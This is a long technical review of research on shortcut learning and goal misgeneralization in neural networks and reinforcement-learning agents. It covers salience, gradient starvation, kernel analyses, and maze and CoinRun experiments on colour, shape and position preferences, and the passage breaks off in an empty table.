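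The standard network in these experiments had eight layers of 128 units and learned from 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the network preferred the amplified one. With enough amplification, it preferred that feature even when the other was more reliable. In one case the shortcut bias was 0.53, where the maximum is 1. Networks also preferred a feature without nesting to a deeply nested one at the same amplification.

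The bias also depended on the network's architecture. It increased with the number of layers when the amplification ratio was 64 and the predictivities were 0.85 and 0.9. When the ratio was 32 and both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks with nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) had a larger bias than otherwise identical linear networks. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias, while linear networks had relatively little. Hermann and colleagues explain this with a theory of which features a network learns most readily. The agents in CoinRun and the maze had deep nonlinear networks, so these results suggest that they would be prone to the same bias.

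### Larger objects and backgrounds

To test whether an object's size works like amplification, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image and trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Each object's colour carried one of the two features. They placed both objects at random, without overlap. The circle covered 400 to 2,000 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or one to five times the area of the square.

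When the two shapes' colours predicted the class equally well, the network's bias toward the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied on it too much, even if its colour was less predictive than the square's. The larger object had an advantage just because it covered more pixels.

The same researchers found a similar effect in photographs of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird indicated the right label in 99% of training images, and the researchers varied how often the background did. They tested the networks on images in which the two conflicted, such as a waterbird on land. Networks recognized the birds more accurately if the training images had larger birds, partly removed backgrounds, or grey backgrounds. Enlarging a bird also hides some of the background, so that result alone can't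 show whether the bird's size or the reduced background made the difference. But removing parts of the background without changing the bird also made the networks rely more on the bird.

### What later work has changed

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, support the effect of size but also complicate it. Their networks had to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A patch appeared in the corner of 95% of the images in one group and 5% in the other. Salience, measured by how quickly the network could learn a given set of labels, rose as they enlarged the patch from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels.

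But a small object isn't necessarily hard for a network to use. A 3 by 3 pixel patch can be very salient even though it covers only about 1% of a digit image. In a small convolutional network, the parts of the output that were learned fastest depended mainly on the patch, not the digit. One likely reason is that the patch always looks the same, while handwritten digits vary.

Lim and colleagues also dispute the idea that linear networks are free of this bias. They show that a linear network favours a shortcut if most examples belong to groups that share it and the examples within each group vary. Hermann and colleagues had assumed in their mathematical analysis that examples within a group vary very little. Depth and nonlinearity may therefore strengthen the bias without being its only source.

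The standard example of salience has also come into question. Earlier studies concluded that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, classify objects by texture more than by shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) challenges this by suppressing one kind of information at a time instead of making two kinds conflict. Suppressing local shape, by cutting images into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the pieces, reduced accuracy the most, to 28%. Two networks with more modern training methods reached 62% and 65%. Hermann and Lampinen's networks had also preferred shape to texture, so a ranking of features by salience may hold only for a particular test and kind of training.

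More data doesn't reliably remove the preference either. It was enough when there were only two features, but not when there were more. Paren built a dataset with five parities, each more reliable but longer than the one before, and no network came close to perfect accuracy on new examples. With 8,000 training examples, the best Transformer reached almost 78%. The perceptrons did better than the Transformers on larger datasets, but still fell well short of using the most reliable parity everywhere.

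### From circles and squares to coins and cheese

The coloured shapes and the circles and squares all appeared at random places, so position never helped the networks predict the label. These experiments are good evidence that salience can determine which of two visual features a network learns, but they don't establish that a place is more salient than an object.

CoinRun's critic relies on the large end wall instead of the small coin, which resembles the results with bird photographs. If size is the reason, enlarging the coin or shrinking the wall should make the critic respond more to the coin.

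The maze is harder to interpret because pixel counts don't show whether the corner or the cheese is more salient. The walls cover much more of the picture than the cheese does, but the corner is no larger than the cheese, and the cheese is bright against a plain background.

The gridworld agents learned to go to the corner even though their input marked the cheese's square directly, which is evidence against the object simply being too hard to detect. To move toward the cheese, though, the network also has to compare that square with the mouse's own, and the experiments with separate features don't measure how hard that is.

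The classification experiments also differ from tasks where the goal never moves, such as the corridor. Both features in the experiments vary from one example to the next, so the network has to detect at least one of them. When the goal is fixed, the positional rule has the advantage of needing less information, which is closer to the simplicity explanation. The mazes of different sizes match the experiments better, because the network has to find either the corner or the cheese.

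Researchers could therefore test the effect of salience directly by training several groups of agents in those mazes, always with the cheese in the corner, and varying only how brightly the cheese stands out. They would then move the cheese and count how often each group reached it. If salience matters, agents trained with brighter cheese should reach it more often. Another set of agents could train with the outer walls in a distinctive colour, which would make the corner more salient instead. Varying brightness would isolate salience better than varying size, because larger cheese would also cover more of the image and train more of the weights tied to particular places.

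Moving the cheese makes the two cues conflict, but the result could still be ambiguous if an agent relies partly on each. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), which compares shortcut use across several families of image networks, adds tests that suppress one cue at a time. The maze equivalent would be to remove the cheese in one test and disguise the corner in another.

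A check based on Hermann and Lampinen's work would take less compute because it needs no trained agent. Researchers could train a linear classifier to predict the location of the corner, and then of the cheese, from the activations of a maze network with random weights. If Hermann and Lampinen's result carries over to mazes, the agent should later learn to go to whichever location is easier to predict.

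### Agents that follow a colour or a label

Agents trained by reward pick up visual shortcuts. In *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) trained a simulated robot to find objects such as a fridge or a bed in three-room houses. In training, kitchens always had red walls, bedrooms green and living rooms blue. The test houses had new layouts, so the robot couldn't succeed by going to a place it remembered.

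With the usual colours, the robot found the object in 68% of episodes. When only the wall colour of the room containing the object changed, success fell to 30%. The robot did worst when another room had the colour it had learned to associate with the target. Those episodes were also shorter, apparently because it went straight to the wrong room and stopped. In one example, it should have searched the bedroom but entered a living room with green walls and ended the episode when it saw the sofa.

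Hoftijzer and colleagues then randomly altered the network's image features during training to mimic a change in wall colour. This removed much of its dependence on colour. When the target's room changed colour, the network's success rate dropped only from 39% to 30%, compared with a drop from 45% to 14% for the same type of network trained without the alterations.

Walls fill much of the robot's view, so the result fits the salience explanation. But the researchers didn't vary how salient the colour was, and they deliberately trained on only 20 houses. The robot may also have learned to follow wall colour because it was useful earlier in the search. A robot can see the colour from a doorway when the fridge or the bed is still out of view, much as a CoinRun agent has to choose a direction before the coin appears.

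A language model can learn to rely on a few words of text in a similar way. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and its reward depended only on the final answer. In each experiment, they added a fixed piece of text to every question of one kind. The text did not indicate whether a question needed a tool, but during training it perfectly identified the kind of question.

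When a label resembling a web index reference had accompanied the factual questions in training, the model searched the web for 40.1% of simple mathematics problems with the label and 0.9% without it. The habit formed only for a tool that the model had learned to use well. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on the mathematics problems hardly changed, and text attached to those problems didn't produce a comparable habit of running code.

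Yang and colleagues also attached text associated with programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the factual questions. This text was just as predictive as the web label but increased unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. Of the agent experiments, this one comes closest to varying salience while holding predictivity fixed. The model had probably already learned to associate web references with searching, which would make that link easier to use. The comparison is rough because the pieces of text differed in other ways and the researchers trained only one model for each.

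They then weakened the correlation for one piece of text, an instruction to put the final answer between special tags. The table shows the percentage-point increase in web searches when they added this instruction to mathematics problems.

| Share of training questions with the instruction that were factual | Harder problems | Simpler problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
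| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect largely vanished between 80% and 70%. The threshold's exact location is uncertain because each row comes from a single training run, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether it would be the same with other cues or longer training.

In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of training levels was enough to prevent most failures, while here the habit persisted even when 20% of the questions with the instruction were mathematics problems. This may be because an agent that runs past the coin loses the whole reward, whereas a model that searches the web unnecessarily can ignore the results and still answer correctly. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty for unnecessary tool use, the habit almost disappeared, even though the factual questions could still be identified perfectly from their text.

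## Two features competing for the same training signal

A classifier that has learned to use colour could also learn to use shape, and an agent that can find the corner could also learn to look for the cheese, but often they don't. According to the learning-speed explanation, this is because networks learn from their errors, and learning one feature first removes the errors a network would need to learn the other.

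### One feature twice as strong as the other

Suppose a model has to output $y$, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. It receives two inputs that always agree, but one is twice as strong: $x_1 = 2y$ and $x_2 = y$. The output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and both weights start at zero. When $y=1$, the output falls short of its target by $e = 1-(2w_1+w_2)$, and the case $y=-1$ is a mirror image. Gradient descent on the squared error, in very small steps, changes the weights at rates proportional to

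$$\dot w_1 = 2e,\qquad \dot w_2 = e.$$

Both rates contain the same error, so $w_1$ is always twice $w_2$. Learning stops when the error reaches zero, at $w_1 = 0.4$ and $w_2 = 0.2$. The strong feature then contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the output and the weak one 0.2. The split is 80 to 20 because the strong feature's weight grows faster and each unit of that weight adds more to the output. If the weak feature had been the only input, its weight would have grown to 1.

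When the features conflict in a test, the output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in favour of the strong one. The model follows the strong feature every time, even though that feature contributes only 80% of the output when the two agree. If the strong feature is missing, the output is 0.2, which still has the right sign. So a test with conflicting features can hide the fact that the model also learned the weak one.

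A second layer widens the gap. Give each feature a path of two weights that multiply each other and start out equal, and let $u_i$ be their product. Each weight's gradient contains the other weight, so a path grows faster the larger it already is:

$$\dot u_i = 2s_i\,e\,u_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u_i(t)=u_i(0)\,e^{2s_iE(t)},$$

where $s_i$ is the feature's strength and $E(t)$ is the error added up over training so far. With strengths of 2 and 1, the strong path's growth factor is the square of the weak path's. If both paths start at 0.01, the strong one has grown a hundredfold to 1 when the weak one has grown tenfold to 0.1. Their contributions are then 2 and 0.1, and the strong feature carries about 95% of the output. In a conflict the output is 1.9 in its favour.

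The strong feature's exact share depends on when training stops and on the starting weights. For a target of 1 instead of 2.1, the share is about 93%. If both paths start at 0.0001, the weak path has only reached 0.01 when the strong one reaches 1, and the strong feature's share is 99.5%.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a similar effect, in which features that appear in most examples of a class slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the idea into a theory of features with different strengths.

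"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" starts with a network that has to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line separates the groups, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly makes a straight boundary possible, though it passes very close to some of them. The network then uses the horizontal coordinate and ignores the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a different optimizer did not change this.

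Pezeshki and colleagues attribute the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. If $m$ is the output multiplied by the correct label, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$. This factor is 0.5 when $m=0$, where the network favors neither label, and less than 0.007 when $m=5$. Once the network uses one feature to classify an example correctly and confidently, that example contributes little to learning any other feature.

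For their proof, they assume a very wide network, two classes and two features that overlap slightly in the training examples. If $s_1$ is the strength of the stronger feature and $z_2^*$ is the network's response to the weaker one at the end of training, then

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0.$$

Making the strong feature stronger thus leaves the network less responsive to the weak one. This effect is the definition of gradient starvation, but the definition compares only networks at the end of training. In the theorem's setting, the loss has a single minimum, which is the same whatever the network learned first, so the theorem doesn't show that learning one feature early held the other back. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) similarly points out that the proof doesn't explicitly show gradients shrinking during training.

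*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) provides some of the missing evidence by measuring gradients in networks that combine several kinds of input. In one of these networks, the dominant input quickly reduced the shared error, and the gradient for the weaker, visual input faded. Adding a separate training signal for each input sustained that gradient. The measurements come from one dataset, but they show the proposed mechanism operating.

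### A remedy that needs disagreement

Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output. The network can no longer keep reducing its loss by making ever more confident predictions from one feature, so some training signal remains for others.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on coloured digits, where the colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Mislabelled examples limited the best possible accuracy to 75%. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, and one with the penalty scored 68.4%. The second network had still learned the colour, since both networks got only 9.4% right when the researchers removed the digits and left the misleading colour. But the network with the penalty was less confident about colour, so the digit could outweigh it when both were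 present. The researchers caution that they used the test set to choose the training settings, both for their method and for the ones they compared it with.

Later work supports spectral decoupling more than the starvation theory behind it. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a linear task in which one feature always gives the right answer and a shortcut ten times as strong gives it 90% of the time. The ordinary model fitted all its training data but got less than 40% right when they reversed the shortcut. Spectral decoupling helped, even though the task violates an assumption of the starvation theory.

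Puli and colleagues instead propose that the cause is gradient descent on cross-entropy, which tends toward the smallest weights that classify every training example correctly by a given margin. A strong shortcut makes smaller weights possible, so the model uses it for most examples and memorizes the exceptions from noise in their other inputs. A penalty on the model's outputs counters this by encouraging equal margins for all examples.

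The size of the benefit also depends on how well the ordinary network is tuned. Pezeshki and colleagues trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities and measured accuracy on the group that the network classified worst. The penalty raised this accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%. Puli and colleagues tuned the ordinary network more carefully and found a rise from 72.8% to 81.4%, so tuning alone may provide much of the original gain.

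None of these methods would help much when the place and the object always agree. In the one-layer model above, the output penalty changes the two weights in the same 2 to 1 ratio as the error does, so training would stop at a smaller output with the same 80 to 20 split. The margins are already equal for all examples, and the smallest weights that fit are still 0.4 and 0.2. In the coloured digits, by contrast, colour was wrong in at least a tenth of the training images.

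### Learning speed and eigenvalues

Another way to analyse learning speed uses the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a training step on one example changes the network's output for another. In a very wide network, this table stays nearly constant during training. Its eigenvectors are patterns of outputs across the training set, and each has an eigenvalue that determines how fast the network learns it. With squared error, the part of the error that follows pattern $v_i$ shrinks as

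$$\langle v_i,\;y-f_t\rangle=e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,\langle v_i,\;y\rangle,$$

where $f_t$ is the network's output at time $t$, if it starts at zero, $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose two patterns have eigenvalues of 4 and 1. By the time the network has removed 99% of the error in the faster pattern, 32% of the error in the slower one remains.

This explains why the network learns some features first, but it doesn't produce starvation. The error on each pattern shrinks independently at its own rate, so given enough time the network learns both. Under squared error, features compete only if they overlap in the training data, and the two inputs of the small model overlap completely. Under cross-entropy, even patterns that don't overlap can interfere, because confidence gained from one reduces the training signal an example provides for the other.

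Lim and colleagues used the kernel to explain why networks learn shortcuts quickly. In a linear network trained on groups of similar examples, a direction shared by a large group has a large eigenvalue. They also worked out how much the network relies on each group's direction after training has converged. For groups whose centres are at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin, the size of the weight on group $k$'s direction is

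$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k}{\sigma^2+\pi_k},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the group's share of the examples and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within groups. Take a group with 95% of the examples and another with 5%. If the variance is 0.001, the weights are 0.999 and 0.980, so the imbalance has almost no lasting effect. If the variance is 0.1, they are 0.90 and 0.33. The shortcut then keeps its advantage however long training lasts.

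Lim and colleagues prove that, with a strong output penalty, a network trained with cross-entropy reaches the same decision boundary as one trained with squared error, and that this boundary can still favour the shortcut. They conclude that the preference for large margins is not the only reason networks favour the shortcut. Their result about the converged network doesn't depend on learning speed either, because it describes the best linear function for the data, which is the same whatever order the network learned its parts in. In this model, the large group makes its feature both faster to learn and more influential in the converged network, but the faster learning doesn't cause the greater influence.

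They also compared learning speed and influence in a pretrained ResNet-18. On photographs of birds and of celebrities, the labels a shortcut would give aligned better with the large eigenvalues than the correct labels did. The same measure couldn't distinguish the corridor's two rules, because it scores a set of labels on the training examples, and "move right" and "move toward the prize" agree on the label for every training example. The two rules would get the same score even if the network later followed only one.

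Separating such rules requires looking at how much each part of the input contributes to the kernel. In the small model, the strong input contributes 4 and the weak one 1, which gives the 80 to 20 split again. This is compatible with a theorem by Hermann and colleagues, who prove with the same kind of kernel that networks with ReLU units favour the more salient feature and linear networks do not. Their formula for a linear network's output also weights each feature by the square of its amplification, but the theorem measures how much the output on the training data changes when one feature's amplification does. They assume almost no variation within each class, so the two features nearly always agree in that data, and shifting reliance from one to the other makes no difference to the output. The shift would show up in a test where the features conflict.

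### When a reward replaces the label

A classifier is given the answer for every training example, but an agent has to find the right answer by chance before it can learn from any reward. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) work out the consequences in a small problem where an agent picks one of two actions and earns a reward of 1 for the right one.

Let $J$ be the probability that the agent picks the right action. It succeeds in a fraction $J$ of its attempts, and each success raises the score of that action in proportion to $1-J$. The average learning signal is therefore

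$$J(1-J),$$

while for a classifier trained with cross-entropy it is $1-J$. At a success rate of 1%, the agent's signal is about 0.01 and the classifier's is 0.99. At 50%, they are 0.25 and 0.5. At 99%, both are about 0.01. So the signal fades after success in both kinds of training, and the real difference is that the agent also has very little to learn from at the start.

Neither effect favours the place over the object. In the two small models, replacing the error with $J(1-J)$ scales the growth of both features by the same factor at every moment. The weights therefore follow the same path at a different pace, and each feature contributes the same share of any given total output. Scarce early rewards slow the learning of both features, and the later fading of the training signal preserves whatever advantage one has gained. Some other cause must make the network learn the positional proxy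 faster.

The agent's own behaviour might also favour the directional rule, because it determines which situations the agent learns from. Early in CoinRun training, successful runs are mostly those that happened to drift far enough right, and each success reinforces the moves that led to it. This could add to the early advantage that the directional rule may get from images without a coin. This is a conjecture, since no published experiment seems to have tracked the two rules through early CoinRun training.

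Following the positional proxy can also keep an agent from finding evidence against it. Such evidence exists only if the object is sometimes in a different place. Suppose a mouse has learned to go up and left, but the cheese is two squares to its right. If the mouse moves right only 1% of the time, it will take the direct route in about one attempt in 10,000. A classifier, by contrast, is given the correct answer on every training example, whatever it predicts.

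Schaul and colleagues show that this competition can stall training for a long time. In their small problem, the agent must act differently in two situations, and its network shares some weights between them. Improving in one situation makes the agent worse in the other, until it has mastered the first and the training signal from it fades. By then the agent rarely succeeds in the other situation and learns very slowly. About 20% of the training runs passed through an extremely flat plateau. The plateaus disappeared when a supervised learner replaced the agent, or when the two situations no longer shared weights.

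The long corner stage in the gridworld looks much like such a plateau, since the mouse almost never moved right or down during it. Confirming the cause would require measuring whether the gradients from levels with cheese on different sides of the mouse oppose each other. The comparison applies only when some levels have cheese outside the corner. If the cheese is always in the corner, both rules require the same moves, so learning one doesn't interfere with the other in this sense.

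### Does it matter which feature comes first?

Training order can matter under the learning-speed explanation, but not under the other two. If learning one feature removes the training signal for another, the order can determine which one the network learns. The ideal learner in the simplicity explanation weighs all its data together, so shuffling the data changes nothing. Salience is a property of the input and the untrained network, so it doesn't depend on training order either.

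Suppose the one-layer model begins training with only the weak feature. Its weight grows to 1 and the error disappears. If the strong feature then appears and always agrees with the weak one, its weight stays at zero because there is no error left to change it. When the two features conflict, the model follows the weak one.

Cross-entropy never quite removes the error, so the strong feature eventually catches up, but this can take extremely long. If the model first trains on the weak feature until $m=5$, the strong feature needs about 800 times as long as that initial training to catch up. Weight decay would shorten this time by shrinking the weak feature's weight.

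Many results fit starvation but also fit other explanations. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) added a shortcut to photographs in ten classes and measured accuracy on clean images. Accuracy was 58.5% when the shortcut matched the label 95% of the time, but 10.2%, no better than guessing, when it always matched. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* filtered a dominant feature, the coarsest brightness pattern, out of photographs of ground surfaces. Average accuracy rose from 69% to 76% as the network learned from finer detail. A network that prefers simple features would behave the same way in both experiments.

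Other evidence limits how much starvation can explain. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports that a network trained on coloured digits learned colour first but later relied mainly on the digits. So a feature learned more slowly need not stay weak, at least when the faster one leaves errors to correct. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* also cites a finding by Chiang and colleagues that optimizers that don't use gradients favour simple solutions too, which gradient starvation can't explain. In their example, the simple solution took up about a million times as much of the space of possible weights as the complex one, which supports the simplicity explanation.

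The evidence from inside agents' networks is mixed. The CoinRun agent that Trinh and colleagues examined seemed to have no representation of the coin, which is what we would expect from complete starvation, but an earlier CoinRun agent had a coin detector. The directional rule could still override a weak response to the coin whenever the two conflict, as the strong feature overrides the weak one in the small model.

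To test whether training order matters, researchers could first train a mouse in a maze with cheese in random places until it reliably went to the cheese, then continue training with the cheese always in the corner. If starvation is the main cause, the mouse should still go to the cheese when they move it again, because going to the cheese already earned the reward and left no errors for the corner rule to learn from. If training favours the corner rule for its simplicity, the mouse should gradually switch to the corner. However, noise in the updates could also cause a switch by making the mouse forget a skill that no longer affects its reward. No one appears to have tried this with a place and an object, but Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that changing the order of training changed which objects their maze agents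 preferred.

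## Maze agents with no positional cue: colour against shape

In the experiments with a fixed goal, the agent could always use the object's position instead of its appearance. Moving the object at random removes that cue, so an experiment that does this can serve as a control. If agents still learn to follow an unintended cue, goal misgeneralization doesn't require a positional one.

Langosco and colleagues tested colour against shape in the Maze game by replacing the cheese with a yellow diagonal line, placed in a random square of every training maze. Each test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also in random places, so the mouse had to choose between the colour and the shape it had trained on. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. This is goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted the mouse to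 collect lines.

Later experiments show that simplicity is at best an incomplete explanation of this result. The argument for simplicity is that a network can read a colour from one pixel but has to compare several to recognise a shape. This explanation also fits Hermann and Lampinen's earlier finding that image classifiers favoured colour over shape.

### Lines that the agent could not see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with the original code and got the same result with several random seeds. They also noticed that the test was biased against the line. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 for the agent, so a square in the largest mazes is two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the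 gem about 20% of the time. When either object remained, it was one to four coloured pixels, with very little shape to recognise.

Suppose the two objects disappear independently, and the mouse goes to whichever one it can see, choosing at random if it sees both or neither. It would then pick the gem about 65% of the time, even with no preference for yellow. So the missing lines could account for only part of the 89%.

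The picture shrinks in the same way when the cheese is in the corner. Langosco and colleagues don't report whether the cheese ever vanished from it. If it did, the corner was the more reliable cue, and an agent that looked for the cheese would have earned slightly less reward in training than one that headed for the corner.

To make the comparison fairer, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a maze of 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends and with objects that stay visible in the small picture. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the training levels.

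Every agent was tested on the same 1,000 new levels. A trained agent typically reached an object in 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. An agent that seeks only one object steps on the other by accident in about 20% of levels, so choosing an object 80% of the time counts as a full preference.

### Seeing yellow through one colour channel

Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line. A LessWrong post about the experiments, *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning*, shows that Agent-3016 preferred the green line and Agent-3472 the yellow gem, though both were equally good at navigating.

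Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace the switch to the way images encode colour. A simple preference for colour over shape can't explain it, because neither a red line nor a green line is yellow. The network receives three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow combines red and green, so a network can find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and earns the same reward in each case.

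In a maze with a black background, an agent that uses only the green channel cannot see a red line, so it goes to the gem. A green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training in that channel, so the agent goes to the line. The agent would therefore seem to prefer colour in the red line test and shape in the green line test. An agent that uses only the red channel would do the opposite in both tests.

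The original mazes had coloured background textures, which are unevenly spread over the three channels. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents with black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. Given a red and a green line, about half of these agents preferred the red line and the rest preferred the green. Agents that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the channel explanation predicts. The choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in the choice between the gem and the red line.

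That explanation is incomplete, and another experiment contradicts its simplest form. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible only in the red channel, where a yellow line looks identical, so the agents should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. Instead they split about evenly, and the researchers say they don't know why.

Some agents may have avoided the yellow line because of its green component. When agents from this group chose between a red line and a blue or green one, some picked the red line more than 80% of the time, which suggests that they were avoiding the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek speculate that these agents may treat blue and green lines as walls.

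### One agent in 512

The largest experiment used 512 agents and a white line, which a network has more ways to find because it is visible in all three channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and looked for unusual behaviour. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Agent-2505 had no colour preference and did well in every test. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were visible in only one channel.

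Each test used 1,000 levels, so a strong preference in one agent isn't a measurement error. It is much less certain how often such agents occur, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90. There were also 22 measurements for each agent, so a search for anything unusual was likely to find something.

The random seed therefore affects which goal an agent appears to have, even when it doesn't affect how well the agent does in training. The set-up can still make one outcome much more likely than the other. With textured backgrounds, most seeds produced agents that chose the gem over the red line.

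This is a reason to be wary of explanations that come after the result. Suppose Langosco and colleagues had used a green line and happened to train an agent like Agent-3016. They would have found a preference for shape, which they could have explained by citing earlier studies that found convolutional networks favour shape over colour when they categorise objects. The 89% is weak support for the idea that colour is simpler if a similar argument could have explained the opposite result. The same caution applies to the claim that agents prefer the corner because it must be simpler than the cheese.

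### How many seeds the positional results have

The positional experiments used far fewer agents than this. Langosco and colleagues report consistent results across multiple seeds but don't say how many, and each training run took about 30 GPU hours. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained eight agents per configuration in Cheese in the Corner. Shah and colleagues averaged their CoinRun results over ten runs.

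Even if all eight agents in a configuration go to the corner, up to 31% of seeds could lead to something else, at 95% confidence. With 100 agents, that limit would be 3%. Training 100 agents with the goal fixed in a corner would take only about 67 GPU hours if training were as fast as in the 5 by 5 maze with the yellow line.

The positional results are better supported than the colour results. Researchers have found agents going to the object's old place in several games, with different networks and algorithms, and they can test for this just by moving the object. Testing colour against shape requires new objects, and the outcome can depend on which ones the experimenter picks. The preference for position is therefore unlikely to be an accident of a few seeds, but researchers could easily have missed a minority of agents that seek the object.

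### When shape beats colour

Brown and Young varied the training goal instead of the seed. Their mazes were 8 by 8 squares, and the goal was a black, red or blue cross, plus, diamond or ring in a random place. They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations of colour and shape. They then continued training copies of each agent on every red or black goal, which gave 96 agents with two stages of training. In another 190 training sequences, the maze contained a second object that did not affect the reward.

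They tested all 298 agents on every pair drawn from 24 objects, including objects with a colour and shapes that had never belonged to a goal. This made 276 test environments, each run for 100 episodes. They used the results to score every object for each agent with the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's favourite in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although most of the agents trained without a second object had never had to choose between two.

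On average, the shape of the training goal influenced these preferences more than its colour did. The cross had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black. But whether shape or colour mattered more depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

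### What remains from the first stage of training

Brown and Young found that their two-stage agents kept preferences from the first stage of training. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage.

The outcome differed when the two goals shared a feature. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The agent already valued the red cross for its colour, so it had little left to learn about its shape. The training curves fit this account. Reward often dropped when the goal changed, but sometimes it didn't, because the new goal had a feature that the agent was already pursuing. Brown and Young note the similarity to gradient starvation.

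Training order therefore matters when the goals share a feature. An agent was often much less attracted to crosses if it met them in the second stage instead of the first. When the goals shared no feature, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young reproduce these patterns with a model that describes each agent by ten numbers, $w$, although the network itself has 4.8 million weights. The value of an object is

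$$v=\phi\cdot Sw,$$

where $\phi$ marks the object's colour and shape, and $S$ is a table, the same for all agents, of how strongly each feature affects learning. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the model's agent reaches it with probability $\sigma(v)=1/(1+e^{-v})$. Simulated training then changes $w$ in the direction

$$(1-\tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,S^{\top}\phi.$$

Learning stops when $v$ reaches a target of $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a constant. If the goal's value is already close to the target when a stage begins, its features gain very little.

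A simplified calculation shows how this produces the effect of order. Suppose all values start at zero, each stage runs until the goal reaches the target, and training on one feature doesn't directly affect the others. Each stage then closes the gap between the goal's value and the target by raising the values of the goal's two features in proportion to their strengths. In the fitted model, the strengths are about 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond. The table gives the resulting values as fractions of the target.

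| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.29 |

Training on the red diamond already gives the red cross 56% of the target value, because both are red. The cross's shape supplies only part of the rest, and its value ends at 0.29, compared with 0.66 if training starts with the red cross. If the two goals had no feature in common, their values would be the same in either order.

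The full model has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with a version that ignores the order of the training stages and one that uses only the last stage. The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, so lower is better. For the middle column, they fitted the models to agents with one stage of training and tested them on agents with two. The last column shows how often each model correctly predicted the preferred object, leaving out near-ties.

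| Model | Loss, all agents | Loss, one stage to two | Correct preference |
|---|---|---|---|
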